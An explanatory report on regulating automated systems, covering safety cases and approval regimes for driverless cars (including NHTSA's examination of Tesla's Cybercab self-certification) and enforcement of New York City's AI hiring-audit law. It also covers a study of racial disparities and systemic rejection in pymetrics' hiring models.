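Even without an agreed threshold, an outside assessor can check how well a safety case is built. In *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Wagner (2026) proposes a three-stage method for this. Assessors trace the company's arguments to safety cases that other experts have reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case, and look for gaps. They also grade the evidence behind each argument. Wagner has tried the method on safety cases from several developers, who could then improve them during development.

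A shared template makes it easier to notice when a company has not addressed a topic such as emergency vehicles. It may help less with dangers that the template itself omits. Wagner helped write the Open Autonomy Safety Case, so independent assessors would need to test whether the method finds serious faults in cases it was not designed around.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the main author of UL 4600, has criticised the companies' reasoning more directly. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), he and the law professor William Widen argue that a lower overall crash rate is not enough. Suppose that over the same distance human drivers kill eight people in cars and two pedestrians, while driverless cars kill three people in cars and four pedestrians. Total deaths fall from ten to seven, but pedestrian deaths double.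 Koopman also argues that good average results do not excuse a car that drives negligently in a particular case.

Favarò and colleagues reply that companies need both low overall crash rates and good behaviour in individual situations. Waymo has a separate criterion for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. This answers the objection in principle, but the Safety Board could still approve a car with a weak result for pedestrians, because no single criterion can formally block approval. Outsiders would not know how weak the result was.

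Koopman has also long urged regulators to make companies follow the industry's own safety standards, including UL 4600. Motional says it applies UL 4600 in a "tailored" way, and Waymo says in its paper that companies should be free to justify departures from the criteria it proposes. Some flexibility is reasonable for a technology that changes quickly. But a company that tailors a standard should publish what it left out and why, which Motional has not done in its assessment.

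### Self-certification and the Tesla Cybercab

US federal law doesn't require a company to show its safety case to anyone. Makers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover crash protection and equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. The standards don't cover how driving software behaves in traffic, so a company can fit its software to an ordinary certified car without federal approval of how the software drives. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was developing requirements for on-road behaviour.

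A car without a steering wheel or pedals is harder to certify because some federal safety standards assume a human driver. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal, accelerator or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA it had certified that they met all "applicable" standards. NHTSA opened an examination the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026), the agency will examine the process and technical data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply.

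The dispute is about what a standard means when the thing it regulates is missing. If a rule says how a driver must operate the brakes, a car with no driver might break the rule or fall outside it. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, avoided this question by asking NHTSA for an exemption, which the agency granted in July (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). When a company requests an exemption, the regulator decides before launch whether to grant it and can attach conditions.

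Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, thinks the examination probably shows the agency is "super frustrated with Tesla", because the agency had made clear in the Zoox case that it expects companies to seek exemptions (Bode, 2026, *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*). Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's current head, said the agency supports automated vehicles but must make sure companies follow the law.

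Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported that NHTSA had proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars. The proposal is one of eight sets of rule changes that NHTSA has begun over the past year, but the existing standards apply until the agency finishes (Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification*, 2026).

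NHTSA's conclusion about the certification will provide little evidence of how well the Cybercab drives. A car could fail because it lacks a mirror that its cameras make unnecessary, or pass and still misjudge a cyclist. NHTSA also began its examination only when the cars were already carrying passengers, which shows the main weakness of self-certification.

### Approval in California and abroad

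US states can control whether driverless cars operate on their roads. California requires permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial service. Other countries give the decision to a vehicle authority or a ministry:

| Place | What the company must show before launch | Who decides | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
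| US federal law | That the vehicle meets equipment and crash standards | The maker, subject to later checks by NHTSA | In force, with no general duty to prepare a safety case |
| California | Where and when the car can operate, its testing record, and that the company considers it safe for public roads | Department of Motor Vehicles, plus the Public Utilities Commission for paid rides | In force, with revised rules since April 2026 |
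| UN Regulation 157 | That a Level 3 motorway system handles set situations and that its maker manages safety properly | A national approval authority | In force in the countries that apply it |
| European Union | That a fully automated system poses no unreasonable risk, through documents, an audit and tests | A national approval authority | In force since 2022 |
| United Kingdom | That the car can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it | The transport secretary | Act passed in 2024, full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
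| China | That the vehicle passes product tests and a safety assessment, followed by a limited road trial | The industry ministry, with other ministries and the host city | National pilot programme since November 2023 |

California still relies heavily on the company's own evidence when deciding whether to grant a permit. But the permit process lets officials ask questions before launch, and they can restrict or suspend a permit without proving that the vehicle breaks a federal equipment standard.

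European approval examines the company's methods more closely. Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, the authority examines the safety documents, audits how the company manages risk, and carries out or witnesses tests. The regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible target. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets that target. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, so no authority can confirm the target by road testing before launch. The authority has to judge the company's argument, as Waymo's Safety Board does, but the authority has no stake in the launch. EU approval alone doesn't give a company the right to run a taxi service, because member states still decide where such cars may operate.

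In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving and sent it forward for a June vote. The draft covers much more than Regulation 157 and would require a safety case and an audit of the maker's safety management. UN vehicle regulations take at least six months to come into force after a vote, so this one doesn't yet apply. The US doesn't take part in the agreement under which countries recognise each other's UN approvals.

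The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which is stricter than matching the average driver. The Act also makes a named company legally responsible for how an authorised car drives. In 2025, the government announced that it would allow small pilot passenger services under a separate permit scheme from spring 2026, before the full rules are ready.

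In China's national pilot, a carmaker and a fleet operator apply together with a city, and the vehicle must pass tests before it can join a restricted road trial. In December 2025 the industry ministry gave its first approvals to two Level 3 models. Driverless taxis have mostly operated under permits from individual cities, so a company may face different requirements in Beijing and Shenzhen.

### Bills that would require a safety case

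The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), the main US proposal for cars, would require makers to prepare a safety case before selling an automated vehicle. The safety case would have to describe the hardware, the operational design domain and the hazard analysis, and explain how the car responds to pedestrians, school buses and emergency vehicles. The transport secretary would have until 30 September 2027 to turn this requirement into a federal standard.

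Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* says the bill would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of these vehicles. However, the bill would not require approval before launch. A maker would choose its own acceptance criteria and give NHTSA its safety case only if asked, so NHTSA might not see a weak safety case until after a crash. The bill would also stop states from banning the sale of an automated vehicle whose maker has prepared a safety case, and would remove the requirement for manual controls in fully driverless cars.

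A House subcommittee advanced the bill on 10 February by a vote of 12 to 11, according to Congress Docket. An industry group representing Waymo and other companies supported it, while unions opposed it (Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). Brooks (2026), testifying for the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, objected that the bill ignores Level 2 systems, which Tesla and others sell with safeguards the group considers inadequate.

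A second bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, applies to driverless trucks and buses. Under the bill, a safety case would have to show that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver, which is a clearer test than "no unreasonable risk". The House transport committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May. As of June, the full House had not voted on it, despite the title of *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), and the committee responsible for cars had not agreed on the SELF DRIVE Act. A narrower Senate proposal, the Stay in Your Lane Act, would make companies define the conditions in which their systems are safe and keep the cars within them (Medill on the Hill, 2026). Each of these bills will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

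### Should a regulator have to approve first?

The best argument for prior approval is that the public bears much of the risk of a launch, while the company makes the decision and gains from it. Under self-certification, a regulator may see the evidence only after something has gone wrong. A regulator that must approve the launch can ask for missing tests beforehand, when the company has most reason to supply them. It can also withhold approval if the cars are a danger to pedestrians despite a good overall crash rate.

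Opponents say approval delays a technology that could save lives. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz*, Senator Ted Cruz blames slow adoption on unclear federal standards and conflicting state laws, and calls for one national standard. His argument supports consistent rules more than self-certification, because a single federal approval would also replace conflicting state decisions.

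Whether delaying a launch saves lives depends on how safe the cars are. Suppose a fleet would drive a billion miles in a year, over which human drivers would cause about 11 deaths. If the cars are twice as safe as human drivers, a year's delay leads to between five and six extra deaths. If they are half as safe, launching leads to 11 extra deaths. On these figures, an immediate full launch saves lives on average only if there is more than a two-in-three chance that the cars are the safer kind. A small launch, limited to 10 million miles, would lead to about 0.1 extra deaths if the cars were half as safe, and would give the regulator some early evidence.

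A more serious objection is that regulators may not be able to judge what they approve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* cites critics who warn that safety cases can give false assurance because they are so hard to review. If practitioners can't say what "safe enough" means, an official reading a thousand-page document may not be able to either, and official approval could make a poor argument look sound. Software updates add to the problem. Reviewing every update will delay urgent fixes, but without any review, the cars on the road may soon differ significantly from the one the authority approved.

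These objections are reasons to approve a launch in stages rather than all at once. A regulator could require the safety case before the first driverless ride, cap the fleet, and raise the cap only when crash data match the company's predictions. Waymo already limits its own releases in this way, but under staged approval someone outside the company would set the cap and be able to see the targets.

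## Hiring-audit laws and how well they are obeyed

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have their AI hiring tools audited for bias and to publish the results. Employers don't need the city's approval to use a tool, whereas California can refuse a driverless car company a permit. In theory, publishing the audits lets applicants avoid employers with biased tools, and bad publicity pushes companies towards fairer tools. But most of the employers that researchers checked had not published an audit, although this doesn't prove they broke the law.

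### What Local Law 144 requires

An employer in New York City has three main duties before it screens anyone with an automated employment decision tool (AEDT). The tool must have had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website, with the date it began using the tool. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

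The notice must allow applicants to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't require an employer to act on a low one. Its duties apply only to employers, although most employers lease their tools from vendors.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for a whole year could owe about $547,000. How much this deters employers depends on how likely the city is to catch them. If an audit costs $20,000 and an employer that skips it has a 1% chance of paying the full fine, the expected fine is about $5,500, so skipping the audit is cheaper. The chance would have to be nearly 4% for the audit to be cheaper. Publishing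 a low impact ratio can also attract a discrimination lawsuit, which gives employers another reason to avoid an audit.

### Why a missing audit is not proof of a violation

For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

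The compliance rate is unknown, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 267 the law covered. It could be anywhere from 5%, if the law covered all of them, to 100%, if it covered only the 14 that posted audits.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on something else. A company that gives a résumé scorer 60% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 40% therefore needs an audit. On the wording of the rule, a company using the same scorer doesn't need one if it weights the two equally and never lets the score overrule the recruiter. Applicants can't see the weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge the employer's decision.

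A tool's formal weight may also be a poor guide to its influence, as the University of Washington experiment showed. An employer could truthfully say that its recruiters make every decision even if the tool strongly affects who gets an interview.

Wright's team lists seven reasons a search might find no audit or notice. The employer may not use an AEDT, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have completed an audit and kept it private to reduce its legal risk. It may have sent notices by email or post, which the law allows, or put the documents somewhere hard to find. Only some of these would be violations, and an outsider can't tell which reason applies. The team calls this situation "null compliance".

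When the researchers asked employers to correct any mistakes, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. That proportion is high given how common screening software is, but many of them could be right because the definition is narrow. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. The law changed at least one employer's behaviour, though applicants benefited only if the company's other methods were fairer.

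The sample consisted mainly of employers that had hired Cornell graduates or offered well-known internships, so the results may not apply to shops, warehouses or restaurants. Gerchick and colleagues searched more widely, spending hundreds of hours over about 18 months, and found 116 audits from 31 organisations, some of them vendors. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Comparing the two figures overstates non-compliance, because some of this software doesn't score or rank people and some of the companies don't hire in New York.

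Checking whether employers repeat the audit every year, as the law requires, is a better test of compliance, because employers that posted an audit in 2023 had at least acted as if the law applied to them. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but matching reports from 2024 for only 13 of them. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool. In 86% of the audits, the researchers also couldn't find the date the tool came into use, which the law requires employers to publish.

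Even the audits that employers published were of little use to applicants. Students often failed to find one after clicking through an average of 19 pages. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not an automated employment decision tool (AEDT). Wright's team judged that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

### What auditors said

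For *Auditing Work*, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors supported the law's aims but didn't think it was particularly effective. One said the definition of an AEDT "creates huge loopholes", and people who knew how the city had drafted the law blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers. Another auditor said the first hurdle was often a client asking whether the audit was worth the money.

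Auditors also struggled to get data. The law applies to the employer, but the vendor often holds the records and may refuse to share them because they are sensitive or could reveal how its product works. One auditor said they had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. The same person said the city gave so little guidance on choosing records that a dishonest auditor could easily pick ones that gave "stellar results".

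Some auditors reported that others in the field still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city forbids. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women. An impact ratio based on that assumption would be meaningless, but a reader of the published summary might be unable to tell. For early audits, some employers used another department of their own company, which they regarded as independent.

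The interviews can't show how common these practices are, and people who sell audits may gain from stricter rules. But much of this testimony reflects badly on the auditing business, which makes it more credible. The auditors also described some benefits. Some clients that had shared little data gave full access after the first results suggested a problem, and one auditor said the work led clients' staff to think about how their companies should use AI.

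### The State Comptroller's review

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's December 2025 report called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

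Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence, and whether employers had posted the results properly. Both work for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

The 17 cases can't be used to estimate how many employers break the law. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the review left out any employer that had ignored the law entirely. Several of the potential violations may also involve the same company, and some may not be violations at all. The comparison is better evidence about the city's checks. Even if only half of the 17 were real, DCWP missed most of the problems at these companies. It had its own enforcement workbook and could consult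 the city's technology office, but the Comptroller found that it had used neither properly.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few. To test the system, the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general hotline, with questions and complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

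A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers are obeying the law. Suppose 1,000 people apply to employers that use unaudited tools, 20 of them suspect a violation, and 10 of those call the city. If three quarters of the calls never reach DCWP, it will hear from two or three people.

Wright's team believed the law gave DCWP no power to look for violations without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP did have that power, and the law's text doesn't make enforcement depend on a complaint. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found that enforcement actions had been rare and that DCWP had not checked whether employers fixed the problems.

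### The city's response and its new commissioner

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to direct complaints to the right staff, monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools more.

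DCWP declined to study why so few people complain, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. These refusals undermine its claim about widespread non-compliance, because it was unlikely to find such a problem without looking for it.

The department has since become more aggressive in general. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.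 But many of DCWP's new priorities concern consumers, such as personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so the extra staff may not spend much time on hiring tools.

City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own workers, including when the city hires them. It does not change private employers' duties under Local Law 144.

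### Laws elsewhere

Most other US laws on AI in hiring do not require a test before use. They ban discriminatory results, require employers to tell people about the tool, or do both:

| Place | Testing required before use? | Notice required? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yes, an independent bias audit every year | Yes, ten business days before use | In force, with enforcement since July 2023 |
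| Illinois | No | Yes | In force since January 2026, but detailed notice rules postponed |
| California civil rights rules | No, but testing can count as evidence in a discrimination case | No | In force since October 2025 |
| Colorado | No | Yes | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut | No, but testing can count as evidence in a discrimination case | Yes | Starts on 1 October 2027 |
| European Union | Yes, usually by the developer | Yes | First set for August 2026, with a delay proposed in November 2025 |

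In Illinois, an employer breaks civil rights law if its use of AI discriminates against a protected group, even unintentionally. It also may not use zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that employers must give notice of their AI use, but that the state postponed its rules on these notices in June, so employers have few details about how to give them.

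California's Civil Rights Council applies the state's existing ban on discrimination to automated tools and requires employers to keep related records for four years. In a discrimination case, a court can consider whether the employer tested its tool for bias, how good the test was and what the employer did about the result. This gives employers a reason to test and to act on what they find. State legislators passed SB 947, a bill on employers' use of automated decision systems, and the governor had until 30 September 2026 to sign or veto it, according to Wilson Turner Kosmo's *September 2026 Legislative Update* (2026).

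Colorado came closest to imposing a broad duty to prevent bias. Its 2024 AI act would have required companies to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops this duty. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the remaining requirements, which are mainly notice, record-keeping and human review. People who receive an adverse decision can correct wrong information and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects that the law exempts many industries and that only the attorney general can enforce it.

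Connecticut's law uses New York's term "automated employment decision tool" but doesn't require an audit as New York does. Employers will have to name the tool and explain its purpose, what personal data it uses and where the data comes from. They can't defend themselves against a discrimination claim by blaming the tool.

A ban on discrimination covers more than an audit law because it can apply to age and disability as well as race and sex. But without required testing, a rejected applicant has to suspect discrimination and then prove it, usually without access to the employer's records. The employer may test its tool privately. DLA Piper advises companies in New York to consider having outside lawyers review their audits under legal privilege, which can prevent any problems from being used in court or made public.

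The EU's AI Act requires testing before release. It treats most recruitment and candidate-screening systems as high-risk, so developers must examine their data for bias and test each system against measures and thresholds set in advance. This puts the main duty on the company that has the code and data, which avoids one of the New York auditors' biggest problems. However, developers normally check their own compliance, much as US carmakers do under self-certification. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

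### Federal enforcement of adverse-impact law

Federal law doesn't require employers to test a hiring tool before they use it. Burrows writes that the EEOC began applying existing civil rights law to hiring technology while she chaired it. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give adverse-impact enforcement a low priority, and the Justice Department and the EEOC have since moved against the Uniform Guidelines. Private lawsuits, such as the one against the hiring software company Workday, can continue.

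The federal change weakens Local Law 144 because the city's law relies on other laws to address any discrimination that an audit reveals. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.6 now has less reason to fear the EEOC, though applicants can still sue or complain to the city's human rights commission. The Comptroller also recommended that DCWP use leads from other agencies, and had looked at EEOC cases for this purpose. If the EEOC brings fewer adverse-impact cases, DCWP will get fewer leads from the EEOC.

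### Employers' objections

Groves and colleagues analysed 46 public comments on the city's final draft rules. Vendors and hiring platforms generally thought the law was too broad and too burdensome. One platform wanted to replace the independent auditor with an internal team, and a vendor objected to the ten-day notice. Civil society groups argued that the phrase "substantially assist" would let employers exempt themselves. The phrase stayed in, and the replies to Wright's team suggest that these groups had good reason to worry.

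Business groups have made similar objections to newer proposals. In October 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce commented on ten AI bills before the City Council (Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). It argued that broad definitions could cover routine office software, and that businesses can't estimate their costs until the city writes the detailed standards. The history of Local Law 144, which is separate from these bills, gives some support to the argument about costs. The city delayed that law twice and, partway through, changed the calculation for scoring tools from the average to the median. One auditor said this change caused delays and extra work.

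The cost objection is strongest for small employers. If an audit costs $20,000, a company that screens 50 applicants a year pays $400 per applicant, while one that screens 50,000 pays 40 cents. The small company would also have too few records of its own to show much. It can share a pooled audit with other employers, which is cheaper but may reveal little about its own hiring. Making vendors responsible for audits would spread the cost among their clients, but the city has little power over developers based elsewhere.

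Vague definitions are a problem for both employers and applicants. The city could make the law clearer by covering every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives the result. The law would then apply to more employers and raise their costs. It would be cheaper to keep the current definition but require any employer that uses such a tool without an audit to file a short statement explaining why it is exempt. DCWP could then check a sample of these statements, and researchers could begin to estimate how many employers obey the law.

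## What records of deployed hiring tools show

Published audits of hiring tools are scarce and often omit the job the tool screened for. A vendor's own records can fill part of this gap. Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its recommendations on 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. With these records, the researchers could check how the company's models treated real applicants after the models had passed the company's own test for bias. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto or edit their findings.

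### How pymetrics tested its models before use

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how the company checked each model for bias. The company had game results from the client's high-performing employees and from the users it compared them with. It also kept a "bias group" of more than 10,000 users who had given their race and sex, with equal numbers from each demographic group.

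After training the model, a data scientist ran it on the bias group and calculated the impact ratio by dividing the lowest group pass rate by the highest. If the ratio was too low, they looked for a different set of game measurements that still identified the employees well. Suppose the employees react unusually fast in one game, but white users react faster in it than Black users. Dropping reaction time would make the model slightly worse at recognising employees but raise the impact ratio.

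Pymetrics said it released a model only if the ratio was above 0.8 both for the top half of scores and for the top 30%. If no model passed, it asked the client to reconsider which employees to use as examples, or abandoned the model.

However, the bias group was not made up of the job's applicants. A model might pass 45% of Black users and 50% of white users in the bias group, a ratio of 0.90. If the white applicants for a finance job resemble its current staff more than the white users in the bias group do, the same model might pass 60% of them and 45% of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. The 2021 audit verified that pymetrics ran its check correctly, but even a correctly run check could not rule out a gap among real applicants. Pymetrics said it also tested its models on real applicants after release.

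### Pooled results and results by position

Pooled across all positions, the selection rates pass the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, if at least 30 of its applicants had given their race. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant:

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions, after correction |
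|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

A two-job example shows how pooling can hide a disparity even when no job favours the disadvantaged group:

| | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
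|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 560 of 800 (70%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 60 of 200 (30%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs pooled | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 1.00 |

The pooled figures make Black applicants look slightly favoured because most of them applied for the warehouse job, where the tool advances a larger share of applicants. If most had instead applied for the more selective job, the pooled ratio could have fallen below 0.8 even if the tool treated the groups equally for both jobs.

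In the pymetrics data, small gaps in most positions probably diluted the large gaps in a minority. Few positions had large gaps in the opposite direction, since only four showed adverse impact against white applicants after correction.

If the models had recommended Black applicants in the affected positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have advanced, a difference of about 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications, or about 25 percentage points. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the most favoured group in a position sometimes leads partly by chance.

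The affected positions also attracted more Black applicants than most, which is why 10.6% of positions account for 25.9% of applications. This is partly because a gap is easier to detect when more people apply. Equally large gaps in positions with fewer applicants may have gone undetected, and 974 of the 1,746 positions had too little data to test for gaps affecting Black applicants.

Disparities between men and women were rare. After correction, 17 positions showed adverse impact against women and one against men.

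### What the missing data could change

About 60% of applicants have no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they therefore underestimate the total harm, because they could not count affected applicants who gave no race and could not test positions where too few applicants gave one. That is reasonable for the total, but the ratio for a single position could be too high or too low if the applicants who gave their race differ from those who didn't.

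Pymetrics told Wilson and colleagues that over 75% of players completed its survey on race and sex, but employers could stop it from collecting this information. If employers' choices explain most of the missing data, the gaps cover whole positions, and the ratios for the other positions are still sound.

The four-fifths rule is a US standard, and only about a third of the applicants with a recorded country were in the US. Some of the affected positions may therefore fall outside US law. Even for US positions, the records contain no data on job performance, so they can't show whether an employer could defend the tool as job-related.

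The study doesn't explain why the gaps arose. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guessed in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that the games may pick up behaviour that differs between racial groups. One game measures willingness to take risks by having people inflate balloons, and Bana said that risk can look very different to someone in poverty. She added that the models learn from each client's current staff, who may not be very diverse.

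The study also doesn't compare the tools with human recruiters, so it can't show whether the gaps would have been smaller or larger if the same employers had assessed these applicants without pymetrics. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, therefore goes too far when it concludes that the tools "increase racial bias".

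The results also don't show how newer tools behave. In the matched-application experiments, most of the recent language models had either no race gap or a small one in favour of Black names, but a vendor that uses such a model would still need to test each position in its own records for a gap.

### The vendor's position

Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's (2026) request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*. In its undated *Summary of Bias Audit Results*, which describes an audit for New York's law, Harver states that men, women and people from different racial groups have "nearly equal chances of advancing", and that the auditor, BABL AI, found Harver's assessments met the required standards for fairness.

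New York's law sets no such standard and lets auditors pool records from many jobs, so a good audit result would not contradict the study. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate impact ratios for each position, and that lawmakers consider giving researchers a right to vendors' data. Pymetrics received bad publicity after voluntarily sharing its records, while vendors that kept theirs private did not. The researchers acknowledge that their findings may discourage other companies from sharing.

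### Rejection from every position

When several employers use one vendor, they may all reject the same applicant, which Bommasani and colleagues call systemic rejection. In the simplest case, the employers use the same model. Pymetrics had 42 models used by more than one employer, and anyone who applied to two employers that shared a model got the same score from both. Few people did so, but different models also tended to agree, partly because they scored the same stored game results.

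Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation from any of them. Of those who applied to ten, 4% received none. If every position independently rejected half its applicants, a little more than the real average of 41.8%, the shares would be:

four positions: 0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

ten positions: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

The researchers' own comparison uses each position's actual rejection rate, so people applying to unusually selective jobs can't explain the excess. The 4% figure represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions. The figure for four positions is more reliable because 35,712 people applied to that many, and about 3,600 of them were rejected by all four. Most applicants (84%) applied to only one pymetrics position.

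It is harder to say how much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor. If half of applicants have a 70% chance of rejection from each position and the other half have a 30% chance, the average is still 50%, but the share rejected by all ten positions rises from 0.1% to about 1.4%. Lasting differences between people are enough to produce this increase. Those differences might be quirks of the games or real differences in ability that ten separate recruiters would also notice.

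To check this, Bommasani and colleagues used the matched applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to 108 large companies. They treated applications with the same name and certain other details as coming from one person. These applicants were rejected by every company about as often as they would have been if the companies had decided independently. The researchers take this as evidence that the pattern may be distinctive to centralised algorithmic screening.

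The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline's team randomised its invented applicants' qualifications. No applicant was consistently stronger than another, so employers had little reason to favour or reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in their qualifications, so ordinary recruiters might also reject some of them repeatedly. A better comparison would track the same real people's applications to employers that used pymetrics and to employers that did not.

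Relying on one vendor would still be risky even if every repeated rejection reflected a real trait. Ten recruiters may make different mistakes, so an applicant misjudged by one has other chances. If a shared tool misjudges someone, it is likely to do so at every employer that uses it. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used another vendor, HireVue.

### Simulating applications to every position

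An applicant might avoid systemic rejection by applying elsewhere. Because a pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same game results, the researchers could test this without anyone applying again. They asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through its models and received results for 939 people and 495 models. Each person received recommendations from at least 52 models.

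But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers built a more realistic list of models for each person. They started with the models that had assessed the person, then added every model that shared at least one real applicant with any of those. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's list and counted how many people were rejected by every model drawn for them.

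A person needed 25 applications to bring that share below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently. The figure is only a rough guide for job seekers, because one shared applicant is weak evidence that two jobs suit the same people. It also measures the chance of a single recommendation, which only puts an application in front of a recruiter.

### AI interviews and what happened to the people hired

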